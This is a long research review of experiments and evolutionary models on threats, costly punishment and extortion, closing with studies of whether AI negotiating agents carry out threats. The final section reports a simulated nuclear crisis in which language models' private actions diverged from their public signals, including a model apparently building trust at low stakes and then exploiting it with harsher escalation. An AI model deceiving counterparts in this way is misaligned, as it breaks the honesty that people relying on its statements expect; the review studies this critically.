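| Punishment after threats | 18.19 | 30.92 | 25.47 |
| The same, with follow-through visible | 15.95 | 29.57 | 23.20 |

Threats raised contributions by about two tokens, though with so few groups the difference was only borderline significant. The extra contributions were worth 1.3 tokens per player. But players also punished a given shortfall slightly more heavily after threatening to punish it, which is consistent with the theory of anger in *Credible Threats*. The additional punishment cost 1.7 tokens. Threats began to pay only late in the game, when contributions were high and players rarely punished. In the last few periods, players who could threaten earned 29.3 tokens, compared with 27.0 for players who couldn't.

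In the third version, players could see whether others had carried out their threats, and could pay to punish those who hadn't. They did punish people who made empty threats. Players caught doing so responded by making smaller threats in the next period rather than by following through more often, and contributions fell back to where they had been without threats. Earnings fell further because players were now paying for two rounds of punishment. An agent whose record is open to inspection may similarly gain credibility by threatening less, but lose some deterrence.

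In 12 per cent of the announcements, players threatened everyone, including those who contributed all 20 tokens. Players who received these threats contributed less, as Schelling's point about assurances would predict. Threats can also cause resentment. Masclet and colleagues cite a trust game by Jian Li and others in which people returned less money when their partner had threatened them with a sanction.

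*Promises, Threats and Fairness* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) studied pairs of students who dealt with each other only once. The seller could invest 60 Swedish kronor to create 100. The buyer then proposed how to divide the 100, and the seller accepted or rejected the proposal. If the seller rejected it, the buyer got nothing and the seller lost the 60 kronor. An offer of 80 to the seller would have split the net gain equally, with 20 for each.

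When the players couldn't communicate, 14 of 40 sellers invested. Buyers offered them 49 kronor on average, and the three sellers who got the lowest offers rejected them. When sellers could send a message with their investment, 21 of 33 invested, and nine of them threatened to reject anything below a stated amount. Four of the nine buyers complied. Of the five sellers who were offered less, only one carried out the threat. One seller who had said she would take no less than 80 accepted 30. When buyers could write instead, ten sellers invested after a buyer had promised a specific division, and all ten buyers kept their word.

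Only one of the five defied threats was carried out, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere up to about 70 per cent. The contrast with promises, where all ten were kept, is more informative. Ellingsen and Johannesson explain it with a model in which people dislike both inequality and breaking their word. If the buyer offers 50 kronor and the seller accepts, she loses 10 and the buyer gains 50. If she rejects the offer, she loses 60 and the buyer gains nothing. She ends up 60 kronor behind the buyer either way, so rejecting costs her 50 kronor without making the outcome any fairer.

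In the model, a seller who cares only about money will carry out a threat to reject anything below 80 kronor if breaking her word would feel at least as bad as losing 80 kronor. If being a krona behind bothers her as much as losing one, breaking her word would have to feel at least as bad as losing 140. By contrast, a dislike of inequality makes it easier for buyers to keep their promises, because a buyer who doesn't want to be ahead is more willing to hand over a fair share.

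This explanation makes a different prediction for the supplier contract. If the buyer lets a late delivery go, it ends up 9 behind the seller, but if it suspends the next order, it ends up only 1 behind. A person in the buyer's position would follow through if being one unit behind bothered them more than a quarter as much as losing one unit. In the estimates that Ellingsen and Johannesson borrow from earlier work, about 70 per cent of people feel at least this strongly. Concern for fairness therefore strengthens threats that would narrow the gap when carried out, and weakens those that would leave the punisher just as far behind.

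People may also keep promises for a reason that doesn't extend to threats. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, separated two motives, a reluctance to disappoint the other person's expectations and a preference for keeping one's word, and found evidence for the second. But breaking a promise harms the person who relied on it. Dropping a threat does the target a favour, so the target has little reason to complain, although the players in Rennes who punished empty threats evidently disapproved of them.

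### A misleading figure from 2026

A recent experiment appears to provide the follow-through rate missing from the older ones. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or with one another. In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Some players could chat before each round, some only before the first and some not at all.

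Anwar and Georgalos report that participants honoured 94 to 98 per cent of their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish in only half of the 108 cases where the partner defected. These figures combine people's statements with those of GPT-5.2, which made nearly all of the threats. All 108 cases come from the games with chat before every round, where 64.1 per cent of the model's statements contained a threat, compared with 1.6 per cent of the people's, or about 544 threats from the model and 14 from people. The model also made at least 94 per cent of the conditional promises. The 50 per cent figure is therefore mainly evidence about GPT-5.2, and the experiment contains too few human threats to show how often people follow through.

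When a partner defected, people defected in return in 32 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the game, and kept it up for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. When they could chat before every round, they let 68 per cent of defections pass. This is striking because defecting in return isn't costly in the way that suspending an order is. A player earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the partner does.

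People who played each other made 932 statements, most only a couple of words long, and none contained a threat. Yet tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, best described how 40 per cent of these people played. Another 28 per cent seemed to follow a harsher rule of never cooperating again after a defection. These estimates are rough, because fewer than three rounds in ten came after a defection and could distinguish one rule from another. Still, they suggest that many people intend to punish without saying so. An AI agent that takes punishment seriously only after an explicit threat would often fail to anticipate it.

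### Deciding in advance and deciding in the moment

The principal of an AI agent decides how the agent should punish before anyone has done anything wrong. Economists often ask people in laboratory experiments to decide this way, which they call the strategy method. In an ultimatum game, for example, the responder states in advance which offers they would reject, and the experimenter then applies this rule to the actual offer. The alternative is to show people the offer first and let them react.

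Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness reviewed 29 comparisons of deciding in advance and deciding in the moment in 2011. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine gave mixed results. One of the few consistent differences was that people punished substantially less when they decided in advance. Anger is a plausible reason, since people deciding in advance haven't yet been cheated.

This is compatible with the results from Rennes, where people announced about twice as much punishment as they later gave. Those announcements were meant to influence the other players and weren't binding, so people could exaggerate freely. A responder who fills in a strategy-method form usually can't influence the proposer with it and is bound by the answers. People thus overstate their future punishments when they are trying to deter someone, and may understate them when they are only planning.

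In 2018 Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch compared people who played bargaining games themselves with people who programmed an agent to play for them. Those who used agents made fairer offers in the ultimatum game and were less willing to accept unfair ones. People who decided ahead of time without an agent also behaved more fairly. De Melo and colleagues suggest that programming an agent makes people think about the other side's position and fall back on norms of fairness. Their finding on unfair offers conflicts with the pattern in Brandts and Charness's review, so it isn't clear whether people will build agents that are harsher or milder than themselves.

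When the target can read an agent's instructions, the punishment plan is both visible and binding. These experiments mostly study those two features separately. In Rennes, the target could see the plan but it wasn't binding, while under the strategy method the plan is binding but the target can't see it. A principal writing visible and binding instructions has a reason to make them harsh, because harshness deters, and a reason to make them mild, because the agent will carry them out.

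### Does punishing pay?

Costly punishment often doesn't pay for the person who punishes. In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak had 104 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Besides cooperating or defecting, a player could pay 1 unit to make the other lose 4. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings. The players who earned most tended to respond to defection by defecting, while those who punished most earned least. This correlation may arise partly because players who happened to meet uncooperative partners both earned less and had more occasion to punish.

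*When Punishment Pays* objects that punishment had little use in this design. With only two players, each can discipline the other by withdrawing cooperation, which costs less than punishing. In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation hurts the cooperators as well as the free rider, so punishing one person is more useful. The experiment also made players choose between punishing and cooperating in each round, whereas players in the public goods games could do both.

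The objection limits how far the result applies to groups, but a buyer and seller are a pair. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) studied pairs in which one player could punish more strongly than the other. Players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well did not make them more likely to cooperate, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

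Punishment can raise a group's earnings if the group stays together long enough. In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared public goods games of 10 and 50 periods, played in groups of three. Over 10 periods, the costs of punishment cancelled out the gains from cooperation, but over 50, groups that could punish earned clearly more than groups that could not. Punishment is expensive at first, but once players expect it, they contribute and rarely need to be punished. The late gains in Rennes fit this pattern.

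For this to happen, punishment has to die out, and two things can prevent that. One is counter-punishment, which means punishing someone for having punished. In most public goods experiments, players don't learn who punished them, so they can't easily retaliate. In 2008 Nikos Nikiforakis let players see who had punished them and punish back. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment at all. Commercial punishments are rarely anonymous, because a seller knows which buyer suspended an order.

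The other is antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who cooperated. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 places in 2008. Players in some places, such as Boston, punished almost nobody except low contributors, while those in others, including Athens and Muscat, punished high contributors about as much as low ones. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms of civic cooperation. Some of it may be indirect revenge by free riders who guessed who had punished them. Punishment of fair partners in the trust game in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* may also reflect revenge. Of the players who punished a fair partner, 46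 per cent had themselves been punished in the first round, compared with 16 per cent of those who didn't.

In 2013, Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange combined 83 studies from 18 societies and found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where people trust one another more. But studies by different teams differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what causes differences in their results. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by running 360 versions of the public goods game under one protocol, with 7,100 people. They varied 14 features, including group size (2 to 20), length (1 to 30 rounds), the cost and strength of punishment, and whether players could talk. They matched each version that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical version that did not.

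Alsobay and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves, and used the second to check the patterns they had found in the first. In the second wave, punishment raised contributions from 74 to 82 per cent of what players had. The researchers measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.72 to 0.68, a fall just short of statistical significance. The extra contributions alone should have raised the score by about 0.08, so the punishments and any other side effects must have lowered it by roughly 0.12. In the first wave, the score fell further, from 0.71 to 0.63.

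The effect of punishment varied widely around the averages. In one setting of the second wave, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised it from 0.63 to 0.81. These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because Alsobay and colleagues attributed only about 37 per cent of the variation between settings to real differences and the rest to chance. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of punishment's effect. The next best predictors were whether tokens started in the common fund or in players' own accounts, whether players could contribute part of their tokens or had to choose all or nothing, and the length of the game. Many features mattered only in combination. For example, longer games made punishment more effective, but how much more depended on whether players could communicate. A statistical model trained on the first wave predicted the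 results of the second better than laypeople or experts did.

Differences in how much people cooperated without punishment may explain part of the disagreement with earlier work. Fehr and Gächter's players contributed 19 to 38 per cent of their tokens when they couldn't punish, so punishment had a lot of room to raise contributions. Alsobay and colleagues' players contributed nearly three-quarters without punishment. When most people would cooperate anyway, punishment can prevent only a few violations, but every mistaken or vengeful punishment costs both sides money.

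How much a punishment costs the target relative to the punisher also matters. Masclet and colleagues ran their games again with punishment points that cost the target only as much as the punisher. Contributions without threats fell from 16 tokens to 10. Threats raised them at first, but the effect disappeared after ten periods and earnings did not improve. Suspending an order is a stronger punishment, since it costs the seller five times what it costs the buyer.

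A suspension costs the buyer 2, and each late delivery it prevents saves 5. Suspending therefore pays if it prevents more than 0.4 late deliveries on average over the rest of the contract, before counting any retaliation. That is easy to achieve in a contract with years to run if the seller would otherwise keep delivering late, but much harder if a complaint would have worked just as well. In Bone and colleagues' pairs, continued cooperation was at least as effective as punishment at getting defectors to cooperate, so a buyer would need some evidence that the milder response fails with this seller before suspending.

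## How could a readiness to punish at a cost evolve?

Many people in these experiments lost money by punishing. A habit that makes people poorer should tend to die out, because natural selection works against it or because people copy others who are doing better. Firms that keep their best-earning software agents and discard the rest would put the same pressure on agents that punish. The fact that so many people punish anyway therefore needs an explanation.

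Suppose that buyers deal with a different seller every month. A buyer that punishes a late seller loses 2, and the seller's better behavior benefits whoever deals with it next. Buyers that never punish get this benefit just as often without losing the 2. Theorists call them *second-order free riders* because they follow the rules but leave the punishing to others. They earn more than the punishers, so not punishing spreads. When few punishers remain, ordinary free riders have little to fear, and cooperation fails too. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) notes that in earlier models, refusing to cooperate with cheats rarely sustains cooperation among more than about ten unrelated people.

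### Punishing people who don't punish

One remedy is to punish the second-order free riders as well. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) studied "moralistic" strategies, whose followers cooperate, punish anyone who doesn't, and punish anyone who fails to punish. Once such strategies are common, no rival can displace them if both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish lose more from being punished than they saved. In the supplier example, a late seller saves 4 and loses 10, which is enough. A lenient buyer saves 2, so other buyers would have to make it lose more than 2.

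The title includes "or anything else" because this condition doesn't depend on whether the rule does any good. Henrich and Boyd's version of the calculation shows why. Each person who contributes to a common project gives up *C* and produces a benefit *B*, which all *N* members of the group share equally. A fraction *p* of the members are punishers, who each take *ρ* from every defector, forgetting to punish with probability *e*. A contributor then does better than a defector if *Np*(1 − *e*)*ρ* is greater than *C*. *B* doesn't appear in this condition because defectors get the same share of it as everyone else, so people would still contribute if *B* were zero or negative.

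Suppose buyers' agents punish any seller that omits a monthly report, which costs 4 to write and which nobody reads, and shun any buyer that lets the omission pass. Every seller will write the report, and any single buyer that stops demanding it will be worse off. The same punishments could sustain a rule against undercutting an agreed price. Building agents that punish reliably therefore makes whatever rule they enforce harder to abandon, even if it is a bad one. People enforce rules inconsistently, which gives bad rules a chance to lapse. Agents that never forget, and that also punish leniency, could keep a rule going after all their principals had come to dislike it. An agent that punishes violators but not lenient agents is less dangerous in this respect, because any principal can drop the rule without being punished.

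The remedy also has a gap, because people who punish the lenient lose something by doing so. Third-order free riders can leave that job to others, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd doubt that people punish those who fail to punish those who failed to punish. They propose instead that people tend to copy whatever most others do, as well as copying the successful. To sustain cooperation without punishment, conformity would have to outweigh copying the successful, which they think unrealistic because no new practice could then spread. But where nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, the only violations left to punish are mistakes, so second-order free riders gain very little and a slight tendency to conform can outweigh their advantage. If a punisher loses a fifth of what the target loses, as with a suspension, and people fail to cooperate by mistake one time in twenty, then giving conformity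 about 1 per cent of the weight is enough. Conformity can preserve punishment in this way, and would preserve the useless report as well, but it can't start punishment because it works against anything rare.

### Making punishment cheaper

The same fall in cost can help punishers without any conformity, as in a 2003 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson. A cooperator bears a cost that free riders avoid, however many others cooperate, while a punisher bears an extra cost only when somebody breaks the rule. If one delivery in a hundred is late, punishing every lapse costs a buyer 0.02 per delivery on average. Selection against punishers within a group is therefore weak when violations are rare. In the model, groups that cooperate more tend to win conflicts with other groups and replace them, and a modest advantage in these conflicts makes up for the punishers'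 small losses.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that modest punishment can produce a good deal of cooperation without competition between groups. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* observes that in theoretical models generally, punishers do well when some other mechanism already favours cooperation, such as group selection, reputation or the freedom not to take part.

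Under the 2003 explanation, the first punishers would still be at a disadvantage, since they would face many violators and bear the costs of punishment alone. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) thought this difficulty came from the unrealistic assumption, made in most models and experiments, that people punish individually and automatically. Anthropologists describe people who gossip first, find out who else is willing to punish, and then act together.

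In their model, groups of 18 last for 25 rounds on average. Punishers first signal that they are willing to punish, and they lose one and a half times as much by signalling as by cooperating for a round. They go on to cooperate and punish only if enough others have signalled too. When four people punish together, each loses a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, and the four together lose a quarter. The loss from signalling has to be large, or liars would signal to trigger the punishment and then leave others to carry it out.

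A punisher gains from this arrangement only in a group with just enough punishers, where its own participation decides whether anyone punishes. If there are fewer, it bears the cost of signalling for nothing, and if there are more, the others would have punished without it. When groups form at random, punishers can therefore persist once they are common but can't spread when they are rare. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles then assumed that group members are slightly related, with a relatedness of 0.07, roughly the average in human foraging groups. Rare punishers now spread if a contribution is worth four times its cost to the group and they require between one and three partners before punishing, but not if a contribution is worth only twice its cost. When four of the 18 members have to act together, groups get about two-thirds of the gains that stricter thresholds would bring. Second-order free riders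 can enter this population, but they replace people who neither cooperated nor punished at first, and the number of punishers stays about the same.

*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) also models punishers who hold back where punishment would achieve little. Its simulations placed up to 1.44 million players on a grid, each belonging to five overlapping groups of five. Some punishers always charged the same fine. Others doubled the fine, and their own cost, in groups where at least half the members cooperated. With these selective punishers, free riders disappeared at a base fine about 15 per cent lower than under the opposite rule, which doubled the fine where cooperators were in the minority. Selective punishers did well because they spent most along the borders between cooperators and free riders,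 where each player who switched to cooperation helped bring about the next switch.

The paper's abstract presents the 15 per cent as a comparison with uniform fines, but in the results it is a comparison between the two doubling rules. The difference may matter little, since punishers who doubled the fine among free riders tended to lose out to those with a fixed fine. Free riders did not necessarily get off lightly under the lower base fine, because selective punishers doubled it in cooperative groups.

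### Paying in advance

People can also pay for punishment before anyone has done wrong, as taxpayers do for a police force. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva et al., 2011) compares this *pool punishment* with *peer punishment*, in which individuals impose fines themselves after a violation. A pool has the advantage of exposing second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't contribute to punishment. Even when everyone cooperates, anyone can see who hasn't paid into the fund, whereas nobody can tell a peer punisher from someone who would never punish.

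In the main example, five players can each put 1 into a project, which triples each contribution and divides it among the other four players. If all contribute, each gains 2. Pool punishers also pay 0.7 into a punishment fund beforehand. Players can instead stay out and earn 1 elsewhere. The figures below are the long-run shares of players using each strategy in a population of 100, where players always copy someone who earns more and very rarely try anything new.

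| Kinds of punisher available | If only free riders pay fines | If second-order free riders pay too |
|---|---|---|
| Peer only | 94% peer | 94% peer |
| Pool only | 14% pool | 100% pool |
| Both | 95% peer, under 1% pool | 100% pool |

Pool punishers who fine non-payers thus take over, but everyone is left with 1.3 instead of 2, because the fund costs the same whether or not there is anyone to punish. Peer punishment costs nothing while everyone cooperates, but cooperation breaks down from time to time and has to start again. Both kinds of punishment take hold only if players are free to stay out, because players then leave a project full of free riders and a few cooperators can start afresh. If everyone has to take part, free riders take over permanently. Sigmund and colleagues leave open how a fund gets set up and who oversees its managers.

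AI agents may adopt peer punishment or outside enforcement, depending on how they arrive at their rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), some rules came from an evolutionary search and others from discussions among agents. The search produced a rule under which agents paid to punish each other, but the agents never proposed one in 30 discussions across three simulated environments. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose. A developer who selects agents by their results may therefore get agents that pay to punish others without having asked for any.

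Some recent models add a contract to the fund. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), two firms do best by adopting different technologies, but one technology earns more than the other. Before choosing, each can pay a fee to join an agreement under which the firm with the better technology compensates its partner. A third party can reward firms that comply and sanction those that don't. A firm's strategy specifies whether it joins, what it does without an agreement, and whether it honours one it has joined. This gives eight strategies, including joining with the intention of cheating. Sanctions apply only to firms that accepted them beforehand, so they are harder to use to enforce a rule that nobody wants, but a firm can also avoid them by never joining. Working on a related model in 2022, The Anh Han found that getting players to take part mattered as much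 as getting them to comply.

### Punishing to look trustworthy

Punishing may also benefit the punisher personally. The buyer with a reputation for toughness punishes so that sellers will fear it. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) describe a different reputation, for trustworthiness, which people earn by punishing wrongs done to others.

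In a model by Jordan and colleagues, a chooser decides whether to trust a stranger. Some strangers gain by honoring trust and others by abusing it, and the chooser can't tell which kind this one is. The researchers argue that trustworthy people usually lose less by punishing selfish people. For example, the victim of the selfish act may help them later, and they tend to have more allies to protect them from revenge. If the difference is large enough, trustworthy people will punish more often, choosers will do well to prefer punishers, and that preference will make up for what punishers lose by punishing.

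Jordan and colleagues tested the idea online. In the first stage, a participant saw one person refuse to share money with another and could pay to punish the refusal. In the second, a chooser learned what the participant had done and decided how much money to entrust to them. Choosers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers, and punishers returned 8 points more. In another version, participants also had a chance to share money themselves. The proportion who punished fell from 41 to 30 per cent, choosers sent punishers only 4 points more, and punishers were no more trustworthy than non-punishers. Sharing was a much stronger signal. Even when participants could also punish, choosers sent sharers 37 points more than non-sharers.

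An agent that wants to seem trustworthy would usually do better to help someone than to punish. Punishing signals trustworthiness only if it is less of a burden for trustworthy people than for others. If any firm could buy the same punishing agent, people would learn little about a firm from its agent's punishments.

### Anger as a commitment

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank proposed in the 1980s that anger solves the problem of the empty threat. In Frank's example, from *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Smith covets Jones's $200 briefcase. If Smith steals it, Jones can get it back by going to court, but he will lose $300 in earnings for the day. If Jones cares only about the money, he will let the theft go, and Smith will steal the briefcase if he knows this. But if Jones would be too angry to care about the $300, and Smith can tell, Smith will leave the briefcase alone.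 Jones then does better than if he cared only about the money, and he doesn't have to go to court.

Hirshleifer separated anger from plain ill will. Someone who always wishes others harm gives them no reason to behave well, whereas anger depends on what the other person does, so it works as a threat. Anger also has to be outside the person's control, because a threat isn't credible if the person making it can stop being angry once punishing would harm them. Others must also be able to see the anger. Frank pointed to facial muscles that most people can't move at will, which make the signs of emotion hard, though not impossible, to fake.

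In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which lets economists model how such a readiness could evolve. In these models, people act on their preferences, which may include a taste for revenge, but only their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, used the approach to explain why people who retaliate can be more successful, even though retaliation can't undo the harm.

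In the supplier example, whether vengefulness spreads depends heavily on whether sellers can recognise a vengeful buyer, one that enjoys punishing enough to outweigh the loss of 2. If they always can, they deliver on time to vengeful buyers and late to everyone else. Vengefulness then spreads, because vengeful buyers lose nothing while ordinary buyers lose 5.

If sellers can't tell vengeful buyers from ordinary ones, they decide how to treat everybody based on the share of buyers who are vengeful. Below 40 per cent, they deliver late to everybody. Vengeful buyers then lose 7 and ordinary ones lose 5, so vengefulness declines. Above 40 per cent, sellers deliver on time to everybody, and both kinds of buyer do equally well unless a truck breaks down. Vengeful buyers lose 2 more than ordinary ones with each accidental delay, so their share gradually falls below 40 per cent and then collapses.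 *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* finds the same weakness in populations that aren't divided into groups.

Between these extremes, suppose that a seller recognises the buyer's type with probability *q* and otherwise relies on the proportion of vengeful buyers in the population. While vengeful buyers are rare, they do better than ordinary buyers if *q* is above about 0.29, the same threshold as for the sincere threat in Gauthier's argument. Once they make up more than 40 per cent of buyers, a much lower *q* is enough. If one delivery in twenty is late by accident, they stay ahead as long as *q* is above roughly 0.02. A taste for revenge is therefore hard to establish, but once it is common it can survive even if sellers rarely recognise who has it.

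Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, proved more general results for pairs who meet at random. If people can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient. Roughly, if it were inefficient, newcomers who recognised one another could agree on something better and outdo everyone else. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Any *strict* equilibrium, meaning one where a player who changed plans would be worse off, is stable. Punctual delivery backed by a threat is not strict, since the buyer could drop its plan to punish without becoming worse off. So others need a way to verify an AI agent's vengeful disposition, such as inspecting its code.

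Visibility may not be enough if the other side can adapt in more ways than these models allow. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that the models usually assume everyone plays a Nash equilibrium given their own preferences. Without that assumption, a seller might deliver late even to a buyer it knew to be vengeful, and the taste for revenge would then cost the buyer 7 each time. Sellers might also avoid vengeful buyers and deal with others instead. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect approach is incomplete unless it accounts for how preferences affect who deals with whom.

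### Extortion

A fixed disposition can be used to exploit people as well as to deter them. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that do this systematically. With their payoffs, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An extortioner looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with a set probability. One of their examples uses these probabilities:

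| Who cooperated last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner | 1/2 |
| Only the other player | 7/26 |
| Neither | 0 |

Over a long game, this rule guarantees that the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. The other player does best by cooperating every time, which brings in about 1.91 a round. The extortioner then cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven and averages 3.73, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson noted that an opponent who gradually shifts towards whatever pays best will end up cooperating fully. An opponent who understands the strategy is in the position of a responder in the ultimatum game, because refusing to cooperate lowers the extortioner's average by three times as much as the opponent's own.

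Extortioners do badly against each other. Two of them end up defecting in every round and earning 1 each, so in a large population they do worse as they become more common. They do best when they keep their strategy fixed and their opponents adapt.

Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested this on people in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014). Participants played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. A generous program took the larger share of any loss when cooperation fell short. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but those people held back some of their cooperation, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the program's even more. As a result, the generous programs earned more in the end than the extortionate ones, even though the participants had made no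 threat.

A readiness to punish may not always be enough to deter extortion. In 2016 Zhijian Wang and colleagues reported that extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer. People eventually cooperated about as much with the extortionate program as with the generous one, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have paid. A supplier dealing with a buyer's AI agent under a long contract would be in much the same position as those people.

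## Do today's AI agents carry out the punishments they announce?

An extortionate program follows its rule exactly. Many negotiating agents now run on language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and have no fixed rule for punishing unless someone writes one into their instructions. Whether such an agent carries out a threat depends on its training, instructions and situation, so the only way to find out is to test it.

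Making a threat, carrying it out and responding to someone else's threat are separate behaviours. The buyer's agent in the supplier example might threaten readily, leave every late delivery unpunished, and give in as soon as the supplier threatened to raise its prices. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on how models make threats and some on how they respond to them, but they know much less about whether a model will carry out a threat when doing so leaves it worse off.

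### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) lead fictional nuclear powers through crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then publicly signaled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, so a signal could influence only later turns.

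The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000 and counted a signal as kept if the action's score was within 50 points of the signal's. The models did not see these scores.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted as signalled | 75.3% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
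| Acted more harshly | 9.9% | 17.8% | 24.2% |
| Acted more mildly | 14.8% | 10.5% | 25.8% |
| Conditional threats made | 241 | 34 | 10 |

The match rates mostly measure how honestly the models announced their next move. A model that announced a ground attack and then launched one scored a match, even though it had made no threat. The 50-point margin is also lenient in conventional war, where the options are close together, and strict in nuclear war, where neighbouring options are usually at least 75 points apart.

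That may explain part of a pattern in Claude's play. It acted as signalled 84 per cent of the time when its actions scored below 200, but only 27 per cent of the time between 200 and 500, where 70 per cent of its actions were harsher than it had announced. Payne thinks Claude was building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it when they rose. Some of Claude's written reasoning supports this. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's shorter account of the study, quotes Claude planning an escalation to exploit the other side's expectation of restraint. An agent that does more than it threatened is hard to deal with in commerce too, because a seller deciding whether to accept the loss of one order needs to know that it won't lose three.

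Conditional threats, in which a model said what it would do if the other side took some step, are closer to the buyer's threat. The models made 285 of them. The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 77 (27 per cent) and held steady or escalated after the rest. Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they worked. But a deterrent threat may have worked if the other side held steady. If one side threatens to retaliate against a nuclear strike and the other carries on with a conventional war, the threat may have succeeded, yet Payne counts it as a failure. Payne also doesn't report how often the models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so there is nothing to compare the 27 per cent with.

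GPT-5.2 made most of the threats, partly because its games lasted longer, but it also made nearly five times as many per turn as Claude. Payne found that it seldom backed these threats with matching action. In one game it warned that it would "respond with appropriate measures" if its opponent seized more territory or used nuclear weapons. On that same turn, Claude used a tactical nuclear weapon, while GPT-5.2 chose only nuclear signalling, the mildest nuclear option on the list. However, "appropriate measures" is so vague that almost any response would fulfil the threat.

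Payne doesn't count how many of the 285 threats the other side defied, or how many of those the threatener carried out, so the study gives no follow-through rate. The closest figure comes from the experiment with human players, where GPT-5.2 carried out about half of its threats but lost nothing by doing so.

GPT-5.2 had a good reputation despite its unbacked threats. Opponents rated its resolve as highly credible 51 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for Claude. They had learned that it did what it signalled, which was usually to show restraint. A buyer's agent could likewise be completely honest about payment dates and order sizes and still not deter suppliers from delivering late, if its record showed that it didn't punish late deliveries.

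### What changed under a deadline

Nine of the 21 games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of these that it played against other models. The other twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and it won six of its eight. Its harshest action in a typical game was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, and to threaten cities when there was one. Opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" 43 per cent of the time without a deadline and 67 per cent of the time with one.

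The other models often failed to see this coming. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of acting more mildly than it signalled and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose exactly that. The simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear action with a harsher one to represent accidents, and this time it replaced the strikes with all-out nuclear war. Payne presents the episode as a model exploiting its reputation for bluffing, but GPT-5.2's choice matched its announcement.

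In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary punisher is toughest early on and gives way at the end, when it has no reputation left to protect. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, which the rules of the simulation could explain. Territory shifted towards whichever side had acted more harshly, and the side with more territory at the deadline won, so a strike on the last turn could still win the game. A buyer gains nothing by suspending an order after the last late delivery, and GPT-5.2's late aggression is poor evidence that it would punish in a case like that, where punishing only brings a loss.

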